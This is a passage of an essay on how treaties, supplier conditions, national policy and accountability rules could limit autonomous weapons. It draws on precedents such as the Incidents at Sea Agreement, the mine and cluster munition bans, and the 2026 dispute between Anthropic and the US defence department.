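A much less public procedure, under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, has lasted longer than any of these. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and cut across each other's bows, crews aimed guns, and aircraft flew low over decks. In May 1967 Soviet destroyers scraped the American destroyer *Walker* on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The two governments signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

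Its rules describe conduct that any officer on a ship's bridge can recognise. Ships must follow the ordinary collision-avoidance rules and keep clear of each other when one is watching the other. Crews must not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights on its bridge. They must announce manoeuvres with agreed signals, and each side warns mariners several days before any dangerous activity on the high seas. The agreement does not limit how many ships either navy has, how it arms them or where they sail.

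When a captain breaks a rule, the other navy complains through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Officers from both sides meet each year to review the cases using charts and photographs. There are no inspectors or penalties, and the navies have generally kept the discussions out of the press.

Most of the evidence that the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement had an effect comes from naval officers, who reported fewer serious incidents after it was signed. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called it a quiet success in a 1985 article. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, about 150 American and Soviet ships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean. Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers, but neither side opened fire. The two navies' yearly meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983.

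Relations were already improving in 1972, so the agreement does not deserve all the credit. It also had gaps. In 1984 a submerged Soviet submarine collided with the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The agreement probably lasted because both navies wanted to avoid collisions that could drown their own sailors. The crew endangered by a breach could also see it at once.

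In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 CNAS report, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model. States would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near other countries' forces and how they should signal what they are doing. Without such rules, a captain facing an uncrewed ship that behaves dangerously cannot tell whether someone ordered the manoeuvre or the software failed, and may have nobody on board to call.

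Suppose an agreement required uncrewed vessels to stay at least 500 metres from foreign warships, and one came within 150. Both sides' radars would record the distance. At the yearly meeting, the vessel's owner could blame a software fault and promise a correction. If ten more vessels did the same after the correction, the other navy could reasonably conclude that the behaviour was deliberate. In August 1940, Britain and Germany had no such way to tell accidents from policy before the bombing of London and Berlin escalated.

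Rivals could exploit such a rule, for instance by using small boats to herd an uncrewed ship that always gives way. Crews may also take more risks with machines than with people. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. A larger limitation is that the 1972 agreement governs only encounters between forces that are not fighting each other. A yearly meeting would do little about a munition launched into a town in wartime, but it could keep an error by a patrolling drone from starting a war.

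### Suppliers that attach conditions

Governments that sell weapons often restrict how the buyer may use them, and the buyer may need the seller again for ammunition and spare parts. The United States had supplied Israel with cluster munitions on such terms. After Israeli forces used them in populated parts of Lebanon in 1982, the Reagan administration stopped supplying them for six years. Israel used American cluster munitions in Lebanon again in 2006. The State Department told Congress that Israel might have broken its agreement, but no similar ban followed. The same condition had less force in 2006 because enforcement depended on whether the United States was willing to offend an ally.

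Canada applied the method to drones. Its government found that Azerbaijan had used Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2 drones carrying Canadian cameras in the 2020 fighting in Nagorno-Karabakh, contrary to assurances Türkiye had given about their use. The government cancelled the export permits in April 2021. Withholding a component has less effect when the buyer can find a substitute, and Türkiye switched to a camera of its own. Canada later eased the restrictions.

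In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the US defence department tested whether a company could limit its own government's use of its product. The fullest account of the facts is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that forbade "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with those restrictions in place.

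That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

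On 24 February Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk.

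Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the department could choose any supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

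The government's main argument was that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a system that the armed forces depend on. The objection is serious because a commander cannot plan around a tool whose terms may change. But Anthropic's limits were in the contract from the beginning, and the department had awarded the company high security clearance while those limits applied.

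The contract was a weak way to enforce a rule on use, whoever was right. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limit and could not directly see how the department used the model. The company could learn of a breach only from someone else, and its remedy was to stop supplying the model. The department had other suppliers and was already phasing Claude out, aiming to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business's *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

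OpenAI's own agreement with the department, part of which it has published, bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Such a clause binds the department only to rules it already has, and the department can change its own policy. A supplier's restriction is firmer if it does not depend on those rules, if rival suppliers insist on the same terms, and if someone can check how the product is used, but none of these was true in 2026.

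### Who is responsible when software picked the target

Suppose the radar-hunting munition over the coast strikes a harbour radar and kills two civilian operators. The commander did not choose that radar, the programmers had never heard of the harbour, and the testers had no recording of the radar's signal. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be blamed in such a case, and that it is wrong to fight with weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

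*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch report, makes the legal version of this argument. War crimes generally require intent, and the commander intended to hit a military radar. Commanders are also liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a machine cannot commit a crime, so this doctrine does not apply. The armed forces and their contractors often have legal immunity when families sue. Stop Killer Robots told the Geneva talks in March 2026 that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

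Those who doubt that there is a gap in criminal responsibility point to the officer's decision to launch a munition that nobody could recall into an area with a harbour in it. If the officer knew that the seeker confused civil and military radars, or ignored the conditions in the legal review, a court could treat the launch as reckless. International judges have held that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. If the officer took every reasonable precaution and the seeker still failed, nobody committed a crime, but the same is true when a well-aimed shell has a faulty fuse, and the law of war has never required a culprit for every civilian death.

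A state can also be responsible when no individual is. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States prosecuted none of the crew, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability. People made every decision in that case, so there may be no guilty individual even when a weapon does not act autonomously.

The accountability gap is not new, as the sceptics say, but autonomy could make it much wider. A pilot's honest mistake is one event with one person behind it. A fault in software shared by thousands of munitions can cause many deaths, each resulting from small and separately reasonable decisions by developers, testers, lawyers and officers. The wrong person can also be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely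 controlled. A supervisor with 20 seconds to review each proposal could easily end up in that position.

Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would pay for unlawful harm from its weapons even if nobody had acted wilfully. This would give victims' families a remedy and states a reason to fix faulty software, though a state that denied carrying out the strike would still pay nothing.

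A well-drafted rule on use can also make individual responsibility easier to establish. If launching without set limits is an offence, a prosecutor would only have to show that the order left the limits blank, not what the officer thought about the harbour. However, the prosecutor would usually work for the same state as the officer. Even the victors at Nuremberg imposed no penalty on Dönitz for breaches of the submarine rule, which their own navies had also broken.

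## Getting armed states to accept the rule and keep it

Under a treaty, a government can demand an explanation only from a current member. Governments can get a rule accepted in four ways. They can negotiate until every military power agrees, as they do under the Conventional Weapons Convention. Willing states can write a treaty without the others. Governments can endorse a political declaration, which has no legal force. One government can also adopt a policy for its own forces.

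| Route | Who can block it | How a government gets out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus in the Convention | Any party | One year's notice, but not during a war | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
| Treaty among willing states | Nobody, though any state can stay out | Six months' notice, but not during a war | Mines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 |
| Political declaration | Nobody | It stops following the text | The American declaration on military AI, 2023 |
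| National policy | Nobody abroad | A new order replaces the old one | American landmine policy |

### The General Assembly vote

On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling on the Convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier, 156 states voted for a weaker text that asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

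The vote overstates support for a treaty. The resolution did not require a binding instrument, so governments that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote for it. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group close to the campaign for a treaty, counts 130 states that have at some point supported a binding instrument. Only 76 had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, and they were referring to versions from before the final week's cuts.

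The committee decides by majority and the Convention decides by consensus, so the five votes against mattered more in Geneva than in New York. The United States, Russia and Israel also own many of the weapons that a rule would cover.

### The November 2026 conference

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with three rival plans for what should follow the expert talks. The details here come from Løvold and from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which worked from the conference documents.

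| Plan | Intended result | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| What the conference adopted | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

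Schialer, who was due to chair the committee responsible for the subject, sought a middle position in the draft mandate he released on 23 October. The draft kept the protocol that the group of seven wanted but gave negotiators an extra year.

European governments took different positions. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were in the group of seven, and Norway had asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". At the September preparatory meeting, Britain asked only for a mandate that could command broad support and preserve the experts' consensus, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia, which has a veto in the Convention, told the same meeting that the expert group should remain a forum for discussions and that taking the subject to any other forum would be counterproductive.

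Russia raised procedural objections during the conference, according to the legal news site Jurist. Russia also cited its own 2024 paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The parties failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, dropped the opening part of their final declaration, and could not formally review how the Convention was working. The final document does not name the states that objected.

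The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "begin drafting an instrument aimed at regulating the use" of these weapons, according to a Swiss foreign ministry announcement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The expert group is to work out how the law of war applies to the weapons, what measures would help states to apply it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The mandate does not contain the word "negotiate", and the ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

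The mandate goes further than the last one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The conference endorsed the elements the group produced, but the group now has 20 days of formal meetings to write the instrument itself, after taking 30 to agree on the elements. It must also adopt its recommendation by consensus. Unless the United States and Russia change position, the 2028 report will either recommend a non-binding text or leave the question open again.

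### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia argue that the law of war already covers these weapons, and nearly everyone agrees. Its general principles apply to any weapon, including ones not yet invented. Breaking Defense (2023) summarised the American worry that a treaty would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses in the countries that obeyed it. The United States added in its paper of 4 November that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

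One earlier American objection is now much weaker. In 2024 the United States told the UN that governments wanted different outcomes because they disagreed about which weapons were under discussion. The experts have since agreed on a description of those weapons.

The argument for flexibility is stronger, but treaties can include procedures for updating their terms. In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals, after Russian agents had used one in Salisbury, England, the year before. The change took effect in June 2020, and no parliament had to ratify it. A protocol on autonomous weapons could put its maximum search times and failure rates in an annex that members can amend in the same way.

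Supporters of new law say that general principles let each army decide what those principles require. Austria warned the preparatory meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The ICRC's paper for the conference noted that the experts had confirmed general principles but not agreed on the content of any prohibition. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had broad support but did not get into the text. PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the two organisations said jointly in August that the gap between what the technology can do and what the rules restrain had widened.

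Suppose one navy lets a radar-hunting munition search for 20 minutes and another lets the same munition search for a week. Each can say that its lawyers judged the precautions feasible and the expected harm acceptable. Some week-long searches are probably illegal under existing law, but there is no agreed time limit that a third state could cite. New law would help because it could replace a judgement that only the attacker can make with a limit that other states can recognise.

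Specific rules would help much less against a government that ignores existing law. Syria gassed its own towns while it was a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a time limit on munitions would not have restrained it. The case for specific rules therefore depends on armies that mostly try to comply but lack a clear standard. Those armies are also the most likely to face the disadvantage that worries the United States. That disadvantage is small for limits that match their current practice, and much larger for a ban on letting software choose among vehicles when communications are jammed.

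### Waiting for consensus

Consensus can produce rules that the main military powers accept. The protocol on blinding lasers has 111 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. Japan argued in 2024 that effective rules require agreement among all the states concerned, including those with the most advanced technology. Japan has a particular reason to think so. Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, and a treaty without these three neighbours would restrict Japan but not them.

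But the Convention has produced no new protocol since 2003, and the last serious attempt failed in 2011. The United States, with support from Russia, China and India, proposed a protocol on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area. It would have banned those made before 1980 and let states keep using many of the others. The United States said the ban would immediately cover about two million of its own munitions. About 50 governments, most of them members of the stronger 2008 treaty, rejected the proposal because they feared it would make the weapon acceptable again. They may have been right, but the largest owners accepted no limit at all. States that write their own treaty may later block a weaker rule that would have covered armies outside it.

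In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that states could make a formal proposal under the Convention if they failed to agree on a mandate. Article 8 lets any party propose a protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Automated Decision Research lists 70 of the Convention's 128 parties as ready to negotiate on the experts' text, which is more than the 65 needed. However, the conference would have to adopt a protocol the way governments adopted the Convention in 1980, which was by consensus, so opponents could still block it.

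### The willing-states treaties

In 1996, parties to the Convention agreed only on the weak limits of Amended Protocol II. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines, though the treaty had not yet been drafted. The United States joined the negotiations late, asked for an exception for Korea among other changes, and left when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban.

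Norway copied the method for cluster munitions. At a meeting in Oslo in February 2007, governments committed to conclude by 2008 a ban on those that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", according to the *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). They finished the text in Dublin in May 2008. In both cases the rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote, so a small minority could not block agreement.

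The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members by 2025, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has about 110 members. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions containing about 179 million bomblets. Some of these weapons were old, and their owners would have scrapped them eventually. But a state that destroys a usable stockpile gives up a military option, which is deeper cooperation than promising not to use a weapon it never had.

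The mine treaty also seems to have changed the behaviour of some states that never joined. By 2012 every NATO country except the United States was a member, so American commanders in Europe and Afghanistan worked with allies whom the treaty barred from helping them lay mines. Between 1991 and 2025 the only known American use of anti-personnel mines was one incident in Afghanistan in 2002. The legal trade in these mines nearly stopped, and in some years of the early 2010s campaigners could confirm new use by only two governments, those of Myanmar and Syria. Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine in 2013, then rose to 19 a day in 2025, although better recording accounts for some of the rise.

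The mine treaty has influenced non-members least in large wars and where governments do not depend on members' approval. Russia has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and Myanmar never stopped using them. The cluster munitions treaty has had less influence on non-members than the mine treaty. Russia and Ukraine, neither of them a member, have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023.

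An autonomous weapons treaty would start from a weaker position than either. Britain, France, Germany and Italy had all made or owned large numbers of mines, and their armies had to change after they signed the mine ban. Of the seven governments that led the call for a protocol in November 2026, none is a leading maker of loitering munitions. To repeat the mine treaty's effect, a treaty among willing states would need to include several that build and use these weapons. A signature from South Korea, Türkiye or Ukraine would matter more than another 30 from states without drones.

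A political declaration can move faster than a treaty and bring in armed states that refuse one. The American declaration on military AI contains ten measures, though Russia and China have not endorsed it. A declaration can spread practices such as testing weapons before use, and later negotiators can borrow its wording. But it is a weak limit on conduct in war, because a government can stop following it without breaking any law or having to notify anyone.

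### How five states left the mine treaty

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Finland announced in April that it would leave too. All five border Russia, which never joined. They argued that it was too dangerous to give up a weapon that an invader would use against them. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

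Under Article 20 of the treaty, a member that wants to leave must notify the other members, the UN Security Council and the UN Secretary-General, and give its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, but a state at war on that date stays bound until the war ends. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

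The wartime clause stops a government from dropping the rule during a war. It also gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to leave beforehand, since otherwise it would have to fight the whole war under the ban. The five governments did leave beforehand. No one can know whether they would have stayed if the treaty had allowed a wartime exit, but they would have had less reason to hurry.

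Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawing from the treaty in June 2025, but under Article 20 the withdrawal would not have taken effect until the war with Russia ended. In July Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty, and several members objected. General treaty law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. That is hard to argue here, because the parties plainly foresaw war when they included a rule for members at war. Members have no practical way to make Ukraine comply, and few want to punish a country under invasion.

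Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty, which has the same exit clause, becoming the first state to withdraw on 6 March 2025. It had never owned cluster munitions, so by joining it gave up only the option of acquiring them. That was an easy promise to make in the quiet years around 2010, and it would have counted for little under the five tests. Russia's full invasion of Ukraine made the option look valuable, and Lithuania gave notice in September 2024, less than three years after the invasion began.

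These departures do not mean that the treaties failed, since more than 150 states remain in the mine ban and most of those at peace face no pressure to leave. But the mine ban lost the members that expect to fight a larger or better-armed enemy, and those are the states that a rule on autonomous weapons would concern.

### American policy on mines and cluster munitions

The United States has never joined the mine treaty, but since the 1990s its presidents have set their own limits.

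| Year | President | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | Promised to join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush | Dropped that aim, and allowed self-destructing mines anywhere |
| 2014 | Obama | Ended use outside the Korean peninsula |
| 2020 | Trump | Let commanders use self-destructing mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances |
| 2022 | Biden | Restored the Korean limit |
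| 2025 | Trump | Cancelled the Biden limits |

Every change of party in the White House since 2001 has eventually led to a reversal of US policy on anti-personnel mines. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the memo making the latest reversal in December 2025, giving officials 90 days, until March 2026, to write a replacement. Biden had already departed from his own policy in November 2024, when he sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines despite its ban on such transfers.

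American forces hardly used the mines under any of these presidents, even though the written policy changed with each one, so the policy cannot have been a major cause of their restraint. The most likely reasons are that commanders had little need for mines in the wars of those years and that using them would have caused trouble with allies.

The policy on cluster munitions failed in a different way. In June 2008, weeks after governments had agreed on the cluster treaty, Defence Secretary Robert Gates ordered that after 2018 American forces would no longer use any that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. This was a serious commitment, since nearly the whole stockpile failed the test. But the deadline was ten years off, the order set no interim targets, and the Pentagon did not buy enough replacements. On 30 November 2017, with 13 months to go, Deputy Defence Secretary Patrick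 Shanahan dropped the deadline without setting a new one. Commanders could keep using the old stock until better munitions arrived.

Congress had meanwhile written a similar 1% limit into the law on exports. The Biden administration used a legal waiver to get around the limit when it supplied Ukraine in 2023. The law still required the president to invoke an exception and take responsibility for it, which the Pentagon's order did not.

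The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons has done better than either policy, in that it has lasted under three presidents. This is probably because the armed forces mostly want the testing and training it requires anyway. National policy seems to last when it describes what a force already thinks is good practice, but only until the next election if it takes away a weapon that some commanders want.

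### Drafting for the day a state wants to leave

When governments disagree, a treaty with an expiry date can lapse, while one with only a review date stays in force. The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons ran for five years and lapsed for the powers that declined to renew it. New START also ended when its term ran out. The Conventional Weapons Convention has no end date, and its protocols stayed in force even when the parties could not adopt an agenda in November 2026. A rule on autonomous weapons should continue by default and have fixed reviews, perhaps every three years while the technology is changing this fast.

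Drafters should not make the rule wait for every armed state to join. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later nine of those ratifications are still missing. A threshold of 20 or 30 ratifications would let the rule start, though at first it would bind mostly states with little to give up.

A new protocol to the Conventional Weapons Convention would inherit that treaty's exit clause, which requires one year's notice and, like Article 20 of the mine treaty, keeps a state bound through any war it is fighting when the notice period ends. Article 7 of the Convention would also apply, so a party would not have to follow the protocol against an enemy that neither belongs to it nor accepts and applies it. The mine treaty has no such exception, since its members promise never to use the weapon "under any circumstances". If Estonia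 joined an autonomous weapons protocol and Russia neither joined nor accepted and applied it, Estonia would not have to follow it in a war with Russia. That would make joining far less frightening for a small state on a dangerous border, but the rule would not apply in the war where it mattered most.

Letting states suspend the rule when an enemy breaks it would put civilians at risk, and they have no say in what their government signs. A drafter could split the rule. Limits that protect civilians, such as those on the area a weapon may search and on strikes in towns, would apply against every enemy and have no wartime exit. A requirement that a person choose each military target could be suspended against an enemy that was systematically breaking it. The 1936 London naval treaty is a precedent for loosening a limit instead of scrapping it. It let its members exceed its limits if an outsider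 was building larger ships. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States used the clause to raise the maximum for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, because Japan would not say what it was building.

The danger of a suspension clause is that governments will falsely accuse the enemy in order to use it. Nobody can quickly prove that software chose a target, so a suspension would rest on evidence that outsiders cannot test. Requiring public notice, a statement of the evidence and an automatic end after, say, 90 days would at least make the suspending government repeat its accusation to extend the suspension. Without a suspension clause, governments would probably do what Ukraine did and announce a suspension with no legal basis, end date or conditions.

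Rules on use have lasted better than bans, at least as law. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all remain parties to Amended Protocol II, which limits how they may lay the mines they are now free to own again. No state appears to have withdrawn from the Conventional Weapons Convention or any of its protocols. These rules restrict governments less, which gives them less reason to leave. But governments also find it easier to stay and disobey, as navies did with the London Protocol on submarines and Russia did with the rules on marking minefields.

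One advantage of a ban over a rule on use is that a government that leaves it needs time to rearm. Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines before they left the mine ban treaty. They had to find manufacturers, money and trained engineers before they could lay mines again, and their neighbours could watch them do it. An army under a rule on use keeps the weapon and its crews. If the only limit is a software setting, the army can have the update ready long before the state's withdrawal takes effect.

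A longer notice period would not help much with this, because other states cannot see the preparation. A limit built into the battery or the memory chips would help more. Removing it from thousands of munitions would take months, which would give other states some of the warning that the need to rebuild destroyed stockpiles gave.
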